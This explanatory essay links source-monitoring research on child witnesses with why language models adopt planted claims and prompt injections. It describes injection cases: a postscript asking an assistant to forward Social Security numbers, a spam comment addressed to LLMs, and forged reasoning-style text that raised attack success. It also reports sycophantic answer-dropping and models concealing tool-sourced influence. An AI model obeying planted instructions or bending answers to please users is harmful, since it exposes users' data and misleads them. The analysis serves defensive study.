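# Source monitoring in language models: why capable models still accept planted claims and instructions

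## Planted claims, planted instructions and the idea of source monitoring

Source monitoring is working out where a piece of information came from, such as whether one saw it, heard it, read it or imagined it. Psychologists use the idea to explain some memory errors, such as when a witness reports seeing something she only heard about later. A related problem arises with language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. During one task, an assistant may read rules from its developer, a question from a user and a dozen web pages written by strangers. Sometimes it repeats a stranger's false claim as fact, or follows an instruction that a stranger hid in a page.

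### A child and an assistant

A hypothetical five-year-old watches a visitor read a story to her class. A week later, an interviewer asks her whether the visitor's hat was red. The visitor wore no hat, and the girl says she doesn't remember. Later, another adult asks what the visitor looked like, and she mentions a red hat. The hat came from the interviewer's question, but she reports it alongside things she really saw, and a listener can't tell which is which. She may not be able to tell either, or she may know where the hat came from and mention it because she thinks the adults want to hear about one.

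The assistant's version of the story really happened. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, described it in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his personal website, titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", that ranked him first in a South Dakota contest he had made up. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were giving his ranking to people who asked. Claude did not accept the ranking, according to Futurism, and the other chatbots occasionally remarked that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying the page was not satire, and the remarks seemed to stop.

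The chatbots' doubts apparently rested on the page's tone, which its author could change at will. The small edit left the source as weak as before, because the claim still came from a single personal website whose owner was also the winner.

The comparison with children supplies hypotheses and ways to test them, but it does not show that models remember or believe things as people do. By the last interview the girl has only her memory to go on, whereas an assistant usually still has the web page in its context while it answers, so its error is hardly forgetting in the ordinary sense. The girl had also seen the visitor herself, whereas no chatbot had a true result for the South Dakota contest that Germain's invention could displace, so the invention only filled a gap. The method does carry over to models. Researchers can supply a false detail through a known channel, ask about it later in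 some other way, and see whether the detail comes back and what source the child or model gives for it.

Germain's ranking was a planted claim, meaning a false statement that someone places where a person or a model will come across it. A planted instruction is a command placed inside material that should only provide information, such as a web page or an email. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. Suggestibility is the degree to which information or pressure from someone else changes reports or actions. The term applies regardless of the cause, so it covers the girl whether she has come to believe in the hat or is only being polite.

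### How a prompt is put together

Every assistant starts as a base model, trained only to predict text. During this training the model learns many facts, such as the capital of France, that it can state without being given a document. These facts are its parametric knowledge, named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant.

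OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, describes the format of this later training. The model learns from conversations, which are lists of messages, and plays only one of the participants. Each message has a role tag that specifies where the text comes from.

| Role tag | Where the text comes from | Authority of instructions in it |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | Highest of any message |
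| Developer | The maker of the application | Below system |
| User | The person using the product, or data that the application passes along | Below developer |
| Assistant | The model itself | None |
| Tool | A program, such as a web browser or code runner | None |

Suppose a user asks which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. The software puts the question after any system and developer messages, converts everything into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes the sequence to the model. The model writes a message addressed to its browser. A program fetches Germain's page and appends the text to the conversation as a new message with the tool tag. The model then runs again on the whole conversation, and the cycle repeats until it writes a message that ends its turn. When it writes the answer, the developer's rules, the user's question and the invented contest are all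 in one sequence of tokens. Role tags mark the boundaries between messages, but the tags are also tokens in that sequence.

A role tag also records little about provenance, meaning where a claim or instruction came from and what it passed through on the way. The tag identifies the last channel but not the author. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in five productivity tips from an article and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. A postscript below the tips asks the assistant to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to an outside address. All of this arrives under the user's tag, although the user may never have read the postscript. OpenAI wants the assistant to write the summary and ask whether the user meant to make the last request.

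The "assistant" tag can also mislead, because developers may send in messages under that tag that the model never wrote. A model that mistakes such a message for its own makes an error in reality monitoring, the part of source monitoring that separates what one produced oneself from what came from outside. The source of a statement can also be lost when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process. The software then cuts part of the conversation, which can remove a page but leave a statement the assistant drew from it.

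### Who may give orders

OpenAI ranks instructions in what it calls the chain of command, because they come from several parties and can conflict. Root rules rank highest. They appear only in the Model Spec, and no message can override them. System, developer and user instructions come next, in that order, followed by guidelines, which are defaults that context can override. The lowest level has no authority and includes tool results, the assistant's own earlier messages, quoted text and images. The model should treat any command in these as information about their contents.

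Putting tool results there protects the user. Someone who sends an assistant to a web page wants to know what the page says about a question, and has not given its author any authority over the assistant. Anyone can publish a page, so if the assistant followed instructions it found in pages, a stranger could direct the user's email or spend her money. Blocking the page would prevent this, but the assistant could then not use it to answer the question. The page's text has to influence the answer without changing the task, which is harder to achieve than blocking it.

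The problem is harder still because people do delegate authority to documents. A programmer who asks for a new feature normally expects a coding assistant to follow the conventions in the project's README file. OpenAI wants the model to judge such cases by context, giving an instruction file inside the project more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page none. In one of its examples, a role tag alone could not settle which parts of a passage to follow. A shop's developer quotes a customer's communication preferences and tells the assistant to use them for style only. The customer has asked it to end every reply with a thank-you and to grant any shipping discount he requests. The correct reply thanks him but refuses free shipping.

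These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced its successor on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", though manipulation by third parties is now one of the main risk categories. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new text also has a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. The same article quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The ranking is a training target and does not show how a model will actually behave.

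### Claims that give no orders

Germain's page contained no command, so a model could respect the chain of command and still name him champion. Under that rule, the model treats the page as information, but the rule doesn't specify how good the information is. An instruction from a stranger has no force, however sensible it sounds, unless someone with authority has endorsed it. But a claim from a stranger may well be true, and an assistant that dismissed every unfamiliar source would be of little use for research. The source of a claim instead affects how much weight the claim should get.

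Some planted text falls between a claim and an instruction. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks the model whether a blog comment is spam. The comment advertises a digital coin and tells any language models reading it that it is relevant and definitely not spam. This is grammatically a claim, but a spam filter that accepts it in effect lets the spammer decide how the comment is classified.

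Companies have a motive to plant claims. Germain told Scientific American about a study of requests for the best product in a category. In roughly 44 percent of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. He also found chatbots passing on health information from a fake study that a company had put online.

How much should a listener discount a speaker who stands to gain? Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, borrowed a mathematical answer from cognitive science. Suppose a speaker recommends something, and the listener may respond with action *a*. The speaker values that action at

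R_joint(a) = λ · R_L(a) + (1 − λ) · R_S(a),

where R_L is the listener's benefit, R_S is the speaker's own, and λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. Speakers tend to choose the words that promise them the highest joint reward. A careful listener reasons backwards from the words to the likely benefit. Praise from a devoted friend with no commission is good evidence that the product is good. The same praise from a selfish salesman on commission is poor evidence, since he would have given it anyway.

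Models weighed a speaker's motives well when the prompt stated who was speaking and what they would earn. Wu and colleagues had models judge recommendations in finance, real estate and medicine, varying how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker would be paid. Judgments from models without extended reasoning correlated with people's at above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, while those from reasoning models correlated at 0.64 to 0.87. On 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, the correlation with the mathematical model fell below 0.2, partly because other material in the segments led the models to give less weight to the speaker's motives. A prompt that stressed intentions and incentives restored much of the correlation.

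A simpler experiment in the same paper used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model guessed the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a noisy image, then saw another player's number and could revise its guess. Like human players, the models moved further towards a number they had "spied" than towards one the other player had offered as advice, so they could tell the two kinds of information apart. Asking them to reason step by step made them move further in both conditions. Both models have long been superseded, so we can infer little from the scores about the systems of late 2026. The gap between the tidy scenarios and the YouTube segments is still a useful warning, because most of what an assistant reads looks more like the segments.

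### Adoption and belief

Adoption here means giving a planted claim as the answer or acting on a planted instruction, whatever the cause. It is visible in the output. A reply that simply names Germain as the winner adopts the claim, while one that reads "according to his own website, Germain won" attributes it and leaves the reader to judge. Neither reply shows whether the model believes anything. Adoption without belief is compliance, which means going along with what seems to be wanted, as the girl may have done with the hat.

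The distinction matters most for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Wu and colleagues trace it, along with several other weaknesses, to training that rewards following instructions and satisfying users but does not necessarily reward watching for motives. A sycophantic model may correctly identify the user as the source of a false claim and repeat the claim for that reason. Better tracking of who said what would not help such a model, though it might help one that mistakes a web page's claim for its own knowledge. Both models would give the same wrong answer on a simple accuracy test.

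### Why this is puzzling

Models that make these errors belong to a highly capable family of systems. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The problems require full written proofs, and models have improved since.

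A system of that kind can still be fooled by a blog post about hot dogs, because skill at hard problems is mostly skill with content. Someone checking a proof needs to know whether each line follows from the earlier ones, not who wrote it. Most hard problems used to train and test models are similar, in that the premises are given and only the content counts. Source monitoring is about where a sentence came from. "Forward the file to this address" calls for a different response when the user types it than when it appears at the bottom of a web page, although the words are identical. Skill with content does help in some cases, since a strong reasoner may notice that a claim is absurd or that no IT department would ask staff to switch off two-factor authentication. It doesn't help when a false claim is perfectly plausible.

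A model that answers a question correctly when its text contains nothing misleading will sometimes give a false answer once that answer is added under a tag marking it as from an outside source. This is puzzling because the model has the right answer in its parametric knowledge and would call the source weak evidence if asked. Planted instructions raise the same puzzle when a model can recite the rule about web pages but still follows instructions on one. The hot-dog case is only half an example, because there was no correct ranking for the model to know. In a full example, the fault could lie in how the model registers the source, whether it uses what it has registered, how heavily it weighs the claim, or a readiness to go along with a claim it would otherwise reject.

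## Theory: how a memory is given a source, and five explanations for models

Psychologists were studying this problem in people decades before the first large language models. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye asked how people tell memories of real events from memories of things they only imagined. In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended the answer to every kind of source, producing what psychologists call the source monitoring framework.

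### How people work out a source

According to the framework, a memory normally carries no label for where it came from. A witness who remembers a knife has to use whatever details come back with the memory to work out whether she saw the knife or heard about it afterwards. Johnson and Mitchell, in the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, explain that different kinds of experience tend to leave different details. Memories of things people have seen usually include more colour, place and time than memories of things they have imagined, which include more traces of the mental work of imagining. People can also judge a source by meaning. Someone may decide that she read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics, and according to *Source memory for advertisements* she can do this with no memory of reading it.

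These cues work only on average. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so people will sometimes attribute a memory to the wrong source. Errors are more likely when memories from different sources resemble each other. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to claim later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own.

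People make most source judgements quickly and without deliberation, but they can also check them. For example, someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party will doubt the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town. Checking takes effort, and people are more likely to do it when a mistake would have serious consequences.

Garrison and colleagues tested the framework on 45 young adults, using familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Sometimes the second word was missing and participants had to supply it. They either said the pair aloud or only thought it, and later judged whether the second word had been "perceived", "imagined" or new. Their source judgements were more accurate for pairs they had spoken than for pairs they had thought, and for pairs they had seen than for pairs they had heard. The second result fits the framework, because an imagined word resembles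 a heard word more than a printed one.

Participants also mistook their own words for outside ones more often than the reverse, even though they recognised the pairs they had completed themselves more often than the other pairs (89.8 percent against 82.8). One proposed reason is that people expect to remember making something up, so when they don't remember the effort, they attribute the words to an outside source.

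### The red hat, step by step

During the visit, the five-year-old who later reported a red hat stores the visitor's face, voice and part of the story, but no hat. Suppose that when the interviewer asks a week later whether the hat was red, she pictures the visitor wearing one. Details such as the interviewer's voice and the effort of picturing the hat could later help her identify where the image came from. If she is tired or distracted, she may fail to encode those details with the image. Poor attention at this stage harms memory for a source more than memory for the thing itself, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*. She may then remember the hat but not that it came from the interview, and careful thought later won't recover the missing details.

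Suppose instead that she was paying attention and stored all of it. When another adult asks what the visitor looked like, she remembers both the visitor and the hat. Her image of the hat is clear and colourful, so she applies a quick rule that clear images are things she has seen, and takes the hat for part of the visit. A slower check, such as asking herself whether anyone had talked to her about hats, could have caught the mistake. This is a failure of judgement, because the information was in her memory and she didn't use it. Telling her to think about who mentioned the hat should help her, but it can't help a child who never stored the interview's details, even though both children give the adult the same answer.

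People can judge a source carefully and still be unable to say later who told them something. According to *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, people seem to store most of their beliefs without a record of the source, even when the source's reliability helped them decide what to believe. They work out the source afterwards if someone asks.

### Does understanding a claim mean accepting it?

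Losing the source explains why the girl can't say where the hat came from, but not why she accepted it in the first place. Psychologists disagree about what happens when a person first understands a claim.

In the early 1990s Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that people automatically accept a statement as they take it in, and reject it only afterwards. In a typical experiment, they told participants they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. Participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE, and sometimes the experimenters distracted them during the signal. Distraction led participants to remember false statements as true, as expected if acceptance comes first and distraction interferes with rejection.

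Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, reply that people monitor what others tell them all the time, mostly without noticing. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to collide with us but still keep an eye on where they are going. On their account, a listener trusts the speaker just long enough to work out what the speaker means. The listener also checks the content of the claim and whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and believes the claim only if these checks turn up no reason for doubt. Against Gilbert, they argue that if people are trusting until circumstances call for suspicion, they must have some way of noticing those circumstances, which already takes vigilance.

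Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, argue that participants in the Hopi experiment had no reason to care which statements were false, since nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. They compared statements like that with ones whose falsehood is informative, such as "Patrick is a good father". Interruption made people worse at remembering that a statement was false, but only when its falsehood was uninformative. In a second experiment, participants were faster to recognise words implied by a statement if they knew it was true than if they knew it was false or hadn't been told. If understanding a statement meant accepting it, they should have been as fast when they hadn't been told as when they knew it was true.

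These results count heavily against automatic acceptance, as does the finding that three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been right before. A weaker version of Gilbert's view is still possible, since Sperber and colleagues allow that people may lean towards accepting what they hear. The Hopi results suggest that people do so most when little depends on it. A human reader might have accepted Germain's hot-dog ranking for that reason.

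Vigilance may also affect what people publish. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, a reply to criticism from the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, Sperber (2013) argues that speakers are honest largely because their listeners check what they say. If that is right, assistants that do little checking will attract more planted claims.

### Five explanations for models

Neither body of theory applies directly to language models, but together they suggest several places where a model could go wrong. Both the division into five explanations below and their predictions are inferences rather than results from the literature.

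Researchers could do four things to help tell the explanations apart: ask the model where a claim came from, warn it after it has read the claim that the source was unreliable, rewrite the text in a different style while keeping its content and role tag, or repeat the test on a more capable model. The timing of the warning matters because, in the usual kind of language model, the internal state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. A late warning therefore can't change how the model first processed the claim, only what it does with the claim afterwards.

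The simplest explanation is that the model has no record of the source. This is most plausible for parametric knowledge, because ordinary training doesn't require a model to learn which document a fact came from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that teaches this by giving each training document an identifier and later training the model to give the identifier with its answer. The explanation is weaker for a page in the current conversation, unless software has cut the page. A model without a record would have to infer the source from the content, and restyling the content might change the source it inferred. If a warning about a source came later, the model couldn't identify which claims it covered. Greater capability would help only with claims that were implausible in themselves.

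A model may instead infer the source from cues, as people do, and an attacker can imitate those cues. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that prompt injection works because models judge who is speaking by how text sounds rather than by its role tag. They forged passages in the style of a model's private reasoning and placed them in external text. When they rephrased the same arguments without that style, the attack's success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. If this explanation is right, a model will attribute text to whichever source it imitates, and a warning about "the web page" won't help when the model mistakes text on that page for the user's. Greater capability does not by itself protect a model, since one that reads style well may respond more strongly to a good imitation.

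Perhaps the model records the source correctly but doesn't consult that record when it answers, like the girl who stored the interview but didn't check. The YouTube results from Wu and colleagues are consistent with this, since the models did much better once a prompt reminded them of motives. Behaviour alone often can't show whether this is the cause. As Ye and colleagues note, if a model's output stays the same when an instruction moves from one role to another, the model may have misread the role, or read it correctly and ignored the ranking. If the record exists but goes unused, the model should name the source correctly even for a claim it has just adopted. A late warning should work well, because it prompts the model to check the record, while a change of style should have little effect. In more capable models, source reports could improve well before behaviour does.

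Alternatively, the model may know the source and take it into account, but give the claim too much weight. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend this view in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They took questions that four frontier models could answer and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed the user, so the source did affect their answers. If this view is right, a model should report sources correctly and, after a late warning, discount a claim roughly in proportion to how unreliable its source is. Changing the claim's style should matter only if it makes the claim look better supported. A more capable model should adopt fewer false claims where it is surer of the answer.

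The last possible explanation is compliance, where the model accepts a claim because it thinks the user wants it to. Such a model could easily name the claim's source. A late warning from the user should work at once, because it shows that the user no longer wants the model to accept the claim. The same warning from anyone else might have no effect, and style would matter only as a clue to what the user wants. Greater capability would not reliably fix the problem, since a more capable model may also be better at working out what would please the user.

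| Explanation | Direct source question | Late warning | Change of style | More capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source not recorded | A guess from content | No effect, or doubt about everything | May change the guess; little effect on adoption | Helps only with implausible claims |
| Source inferred from cues that can be imitated | Names the imitated source | Misses text that the model assigns to another source | Large effect on source reports and adoption | No gain unless role tags come to outweigh style |
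| Source recorded but not used | Correct | Strong effect, on that source's claims only | Little effect | Source reports may improve before behaviour |
| Claim given too much weight | Correct | Reduces adoption in line with stated reliability | Little effect unless support seems to change | Fewer adoptions where the model is sure |
| Compliance without belief | Correct | Works if it changes what the user seems to want | Little effect unless it changes what the user seems to want | No dependable gain |

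More than one of these explanations may be true of the same model. For example, a model could misread the source of a web page and also give in to a user even when it has correctly tracked that the claim came from the user.

### Telling excess weight from compliance

"Too much weight" needs a standard, and probability theory supplies one. Suppose a question has *n* options, and a source names the right one with probability *r* and spreads its errors evenly over the others. Its word should multiply the odds of the named option, against any other option, by

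r(n − 1) / (1 − r).

With four options, a source that is right 90 percent of the time should raise the odds of the answer it gives by a factor of 27. A source that is right a quarter of the time should leave the odds unchanged. A model that favours its own answer over the 90 percent source's answer should switch if it does so by 10 to 1, but not if it does so by 100 to 1. A model can therefore weigh a source correctly and still adopt a false claim.

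Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure the weight that models actually give. They compare the probability *p* of the model's own answer with that of the suggested one:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. A model that starts out more confident will switch less often, even if it gives the claim the same weight. By the standard above, the push should equal the logarithm of the factor that the source deserves.

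Some models respond to a source's stated reliability much as a weighing account predicts, while others hardly respond at all. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model adopted a wrong answer in 1.3 percent of cases when the prompt described its source as right 20 percent of the time, and in 58.6 percent when the prompt described the source as right 90 percent of the time. A Qwen model stayed between about 26 and 28 percent throughout, so a warning about reliability would probably have little effect on it. The prompts gave the reliability alongside the claim, so this is only indirect evidence about warnings that come after the claim.

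Shapira and colleagues tested compliance by telling models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. In both conditions, they also told models that only factual correctness would count. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both, which is evidence against the explanation that models tell the user one thing but would give a different answer in private. The result doesn't rule out a trained habit of agreement, which might persist even when the user won't see the answer.

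Yao and colleagues found stronger signs of compliance when a user objected after the model had answered. They compared 13 open models at different stages of training. When the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained model dropped them more often than its base model did. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. This looks like compliance, because firm answers should be harder to overturn if a model is treating the objection as evidence. When a claim appeared in the prompt before the question, every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable speaker. Together, these results suggest that models learn to weigh claims during pretraining and acquire much of their readiness to back down in post-training.

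### Why rewards for right answers may not teach source tracking

Developers train models on mathematics and code partly by rewarding right answers, and most of these problems can be solved from their content alone. Sperber and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Grice's point that someone who presents a logical argument wants the listener to be persuaded by the premises, not by trust in the speaker. This kind of training therefore seems to put little pressure on a model to track sources, though this too is an inference, and its strength depends on what else the training includes.

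Where the source does matter, a model may be able to judge it by style alone. Users and web pages usually write differently in ordinary conversations, so this shortcut will seldom be wrong. Training against attacks can also leave a model relying on a shortcut. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that ignores a command in a web page because it recognises the page as outside data from one that has memorised requests for secret files as a common attack. Both would pass a test of familiar attacks, but memorisation is unreliable against new ones.

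A reward for the final answer also gives a model no reason to disclose what influenced it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared hints about a user's preferences that came through a tool with hints from the user. It tested 15 models on five kinds of material, such as emails and notes. In 74 of 75 comparisons, models more often adopted a hint without mentioning it when it came through the tool. The study does not establish why, but it means that a model's failure to mention a source is poor evidence that the source had no effect.

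A model can also misidentify the source of something it read or wrote a moment ago. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) found that six models could always identify a word they had just produced, but did much worse when asked after a block of words. They often failed even on words supplied to them that they had copied correctly, so misreading could not fully explain the errors.

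Rewarding right answers could teach a model to track sources, but some problems would have to include misleading documents that the model could identify only by their origin. The same sentence, in the same style, would need to be trustworthy under one role tag and not under another, so that the model could not get the answer from wording or plausibility alone.

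## Experiments with child witnesses

To test how suggestible children are, psychologists stage an event, plant a false detail about it and later ask the children what happened. Because they control both the event and the suggestion, they can usually trace a false detail in a child's report to its source. Many of the best-known experiments followed a series of American court cases in the 1980s and early 1990s in which young children accused day-care staff of sexual abuse. According to *Sources of Unreliable Testimony from Children* (Poole, Dickinson and Brubacher, 2014), some of the allegations were clearly impossible. Researchers began recreating features of the cases to see what children would say.

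In Texas v. Macias, an influential case that did not involve a day-care centre, a girl testified that she had seen the defendant at his trailer with blood on his shirt and a weapon in his hand. The court sentenced him to death. The girl's mother had often told her he was a bad man, and adults had questioned her repeatedly. The defendant worked in a salsa factory, and 12 days before his scheduled execution the girl swore that she hadn't known at first whether the red stuff was blood or chili. She also said she had given uncertain answers "because I wanted to help the adults". The man eventually went free.

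### Sam Stone

In *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports*, Leichtman and Ceci (1995) based an experiment on the man's bad reputation and the repeated suggestive interviews in that case. They studied 176 children aged three to six in eight day-care classrooms. A stranger called Sam Stone came in during story time, said hello, remarked that the story was one of his favourites, walked around the room, waved and left. The visit lasted about two minutes, and he damaged nothing.

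Research assistants told some classes about Sam Stone before he visited. Every week for a month, these children heard three stories in which he was kind but clumsy. In one he broke a Barbie doll's arm, and in another he spilled Coca-Cola on someone. Some classes had four suggestive interviews after the visit. In the first, the interviewer showed each child a torn book and a stained teddy bear and asked who might have damaged them. From the second interview on, she spoke as if Sam Stone had done it, asking whether he had ripped the book on purpose or by accident, and whether he had used his hands or scissors. A child who picked either answer had accepted that he ripped it, and probably had to picture him doing so. By the fourth interview, she was asking what the teacher had said when she found out about the damage.

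The four conditions were the stories alone, the suggestive interviews alone, both, and neither. Children who didn't get suggestive interviews had four neutral ones instead. Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked every child to describe everything that had happened. She then said she had heard something about a book and a teddy bear, and asked what the child knew. If a child blamed Sam Stone, she asked whether the child had seen him do it "with your own eyes". If the child said yes, she asked a leading question suggesting that the child hadn't really seen it.

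The table gives the results for the three- and four-year-olds. The first column of figures is the percentage of children who volunteered a false claim. The other columns are mostly percentages of answers, because the interviewer asked each child about two objects.

| Condition | Volunteered a misdeed | Blamed him when asked | Claimed to have seen it | Kept to the claim when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
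| Neither | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Stories only | 0 | 37 | 18 | 10 |
| Suggestive interviews only | 21 | 53 | 35 | 12 |
| Both | 46 | 72 | 44 | 21 |

The five- and six-year-olds did better but were still affected. Without being prompted, 14 percent of them reported a misdeed after suggestive interviews alone, and 30 percent did so after both the stories and the interviews. Only two of the 22 older children in the interviews-only group kept to a false claim when challenged.

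Many of the younger children could separate what they had seen from what they had heard, at least when someone asked. In the group with both influences, false claims fell from 72 to 44 percent when the interviewer asked whether the children had seen the events with their own eyes. The further fall to 21 percent, after the interviewer said "You didn't really see him do this, did you?", is harder to interpret because that is itself a leading question. Some children may have remembered the truth, and others may have just agreed with the new adult. Leichtman and Ceci did not challenge true reports in the same way, so we can't tell how many of those the children would also have withdrawn.

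Another weakness is that the researchers assigned whole classrooms to conditions, to stop classmates from comparing their experiences. There were only eight classrooms, so one unusual class could have shifted the results for its condition, though the differences between conditions are large.

Some of the false reports were elaborate. One child said that Sam Stone took the bear to a bathroom, soaked it with hot water and then rubbed crayon on it. Leichtman and Ceci showed videotapes of three children to 119 researchers and clinicians who worked on children's testimony. They rated the girl who made the most false claims as the most credible and the girl whose account was entirely accurate as the least credible. More than 1,500 mental health professionals who later watched the same tapes also did no better than chance, though three hand-picked children are not enough to establish how often experts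 fail.

Leichtman and Ceci couldn't tell from their data whether the children believed what they said, but they suggested that two processes might have worked in sequence. A child may first go along with the interviewer for social reasons, then picture the misdeed so often over the following weeks that she mistakes the picture for a memory. A single interview at the end can't show whether her report is still compliance or has become a source error.

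### A story read by a parent

The Sam Stone interviewers put a lot of pressure on the children. Poole and Lindsay (2001) used a much gentler method in *Children's eyewitness reports after exposure to misinformation from parents*. They had 114 children aged three to eight visit a man called Mr. Science, who showed each child four demonstrations, such as floating a paper clip with a magnet or lifting newsprint with putty. About three months later, parents read each child a story called "A Visit to Mr. Science", which described two demonstrations the child had seen, two the child hadn't, and an unpleasant touch that had never happened. In one version Mr. Science wiped the child's face with a cloth that tasted "really yucky", and in the other he pressed a sticker hard onto the child's stomach.

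An interviewer then asked the children to describe the real visit, telling them not to guess or make anything up. Many of them described events from the story, and at this stage the older children were no less suggestible than the younger ones. When the interviewer asked directly about the touch, 33 to 42 percent of the children in each age group whose story had mentioned it falsely said that it had happened. Among children whose story hadn't mentioned it, only four-year-olds made false reports, and 16 percent of them did so.

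Poole and Lindsay's *Supplementary Report* (2001) shows how hard these errors would be for an interviewer to spot. Only 23 of the 114 children mentioned the story while answering questions about the science visit, and only seven of those clearly rejected an event because it came from the story. When children answered direct questions with a description, they gave about as much detail for demonstrations they had only heard about as for ones they had seen. Some children denied an event and then described it. When a child said no to the question about touching, the interviewer still asked, "Can you tell me about that yucky thing?" or a similar question about the sticker. Of the three- and four-year-olds who had correctly said no about a touch from their story, 43 percent then gave some kind of description.

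A month later, an age difference had appeared. About 55 percent of the three- and four-year-olds now said the touch had happened, compared with 22 percent of the five- and six-year-olds and 13 percent of the seven- and eight-year-olds. The rate may have dropped among the older children partly because the interviewer had ended the previous interview by explaining the difference between the story and the visit and asking about each event's source. At the time, those questions had cut false reports of touching from 36 to 16 percent among children aged five and over, but had made no difference among the three- and four-year-olds. Many of the older children could evidently work out where the touch came from, but did so only when asked. This resembles the explanation that models record the source but don't use it.

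Children also adopt claims from people who aren't interviewing them. Poole and colleagues describe a study in which three- to six-year-olds watched a magician fail to pull a rabbit out of a hat. Some then overheard two adults saying that a rabbit was loose in the school, while others only mixed with those children afterwards. Four weeks later, 95 percent of the five- and six-year-olds who had overheard the adults reported the loose rabbit, as did all of those who had only talked to classmates and 11 percent of a group that hadn't heard the rumour. When asked about the source, children who had got the rumour from classmates were more likely to say they had seen the rabbit themselves (35 percent) than those who had overheard the adults (10 percent).

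### An injection remembered a year later

Children might be harder to mislead about their own bodies than about a torn book or a loose rabbit, which may not matter much to them. *I Hardly Cried When I Got My Shot!* (Bruck, Ceci and colleagues, 1995) tested this with five-year-olds who were getting a routine injection from their paediatrician. Right after the injection, a research assistant told each child that it had hurt, that it hadn't hurt, or just that it was over. A week later, 75 children used piles of poker chips to show how much it had hurt and pointed to cartoon faces to show how much they had cried. The assistant's comment made no detectable difference to their answers. However, parents' diaries showed that about a third of the children who were told that it hurt, or that it didn't, later heard the opposite from someone else.

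The researchers went back to 66 of the original children an average of 11 months after the injection. In three sessions over two weeks, an interviewer told some of them that they had been brave and hadn't cried, and told the rest nothing about how they had reacted. In a fourth session, the children rated the injection again. Average pain ratings on the five-point scale fell from 3.7 to 1.9 in the group told they had been brave, and from 3.3 to 2.5 in the other group. Crying ratings fell from 3.6 to 2.7 in the first group but did not fall in the second.

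The interviewer also misled some children about who had done what. In reality, the male paediatrician had given the injection and an oral vaccine, and a female research assistant had shown the children a poster, given them treats and read them a story. About a third of the children who heard that the assistant had given the injection later said so, compared with one of the 32 who hadn't heard this. Nearly half of the misled children's false claims came in answer to open questions such as "Tell me everything that happened". Children who hadn't been misled made fewer errors, all but one of them when the interviewer asked directly who had done something.

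Bruck and colleagues thought that compliance could not explain all their results. Of the children who had heard that the assistant gave the injection and the vaccine, 38 percent also said she had given them a check-up, which nobody had told them. None of the other children said this. The researchers inferred that the children had used their knowledge of doctors to reason that someone who gives injections probably does check-ups too. Two details of the procedure weaken this evidence a little. In the third session, the interviewer had asked the misled children whether anyone looked in their ears "when Laurie (RA) gave you your shot", which associated the assistant with a check-up. The interviewer who asked for the final account had also made the false suggestions, so some children may have been telling her what she seemed to believe.

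Children who recalled more of the visit in the first session were no better at resisting the suggestions, and neither were those who scored higher on a vocabulary test. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result goes against the common assumption that suggestions work mainly where the original memory is weak.

### What the interviewer does

The paediatrician study suggests that one remark has little effect and that repetition over several sessions has much more, although the later suggestions also came after a long delay. Bruck, Ceci and Hembrooke (2002), in *The nature of children's true and false narratives*, argue that the interviewer's bias is what makes an interview suggestive. A biased interviewer already believes that something happened and looks only for confirmation. She accepts answers that fit her belief, even bizarre ones, and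 when an answer doesn't fit, she challenges it or repeats the question.

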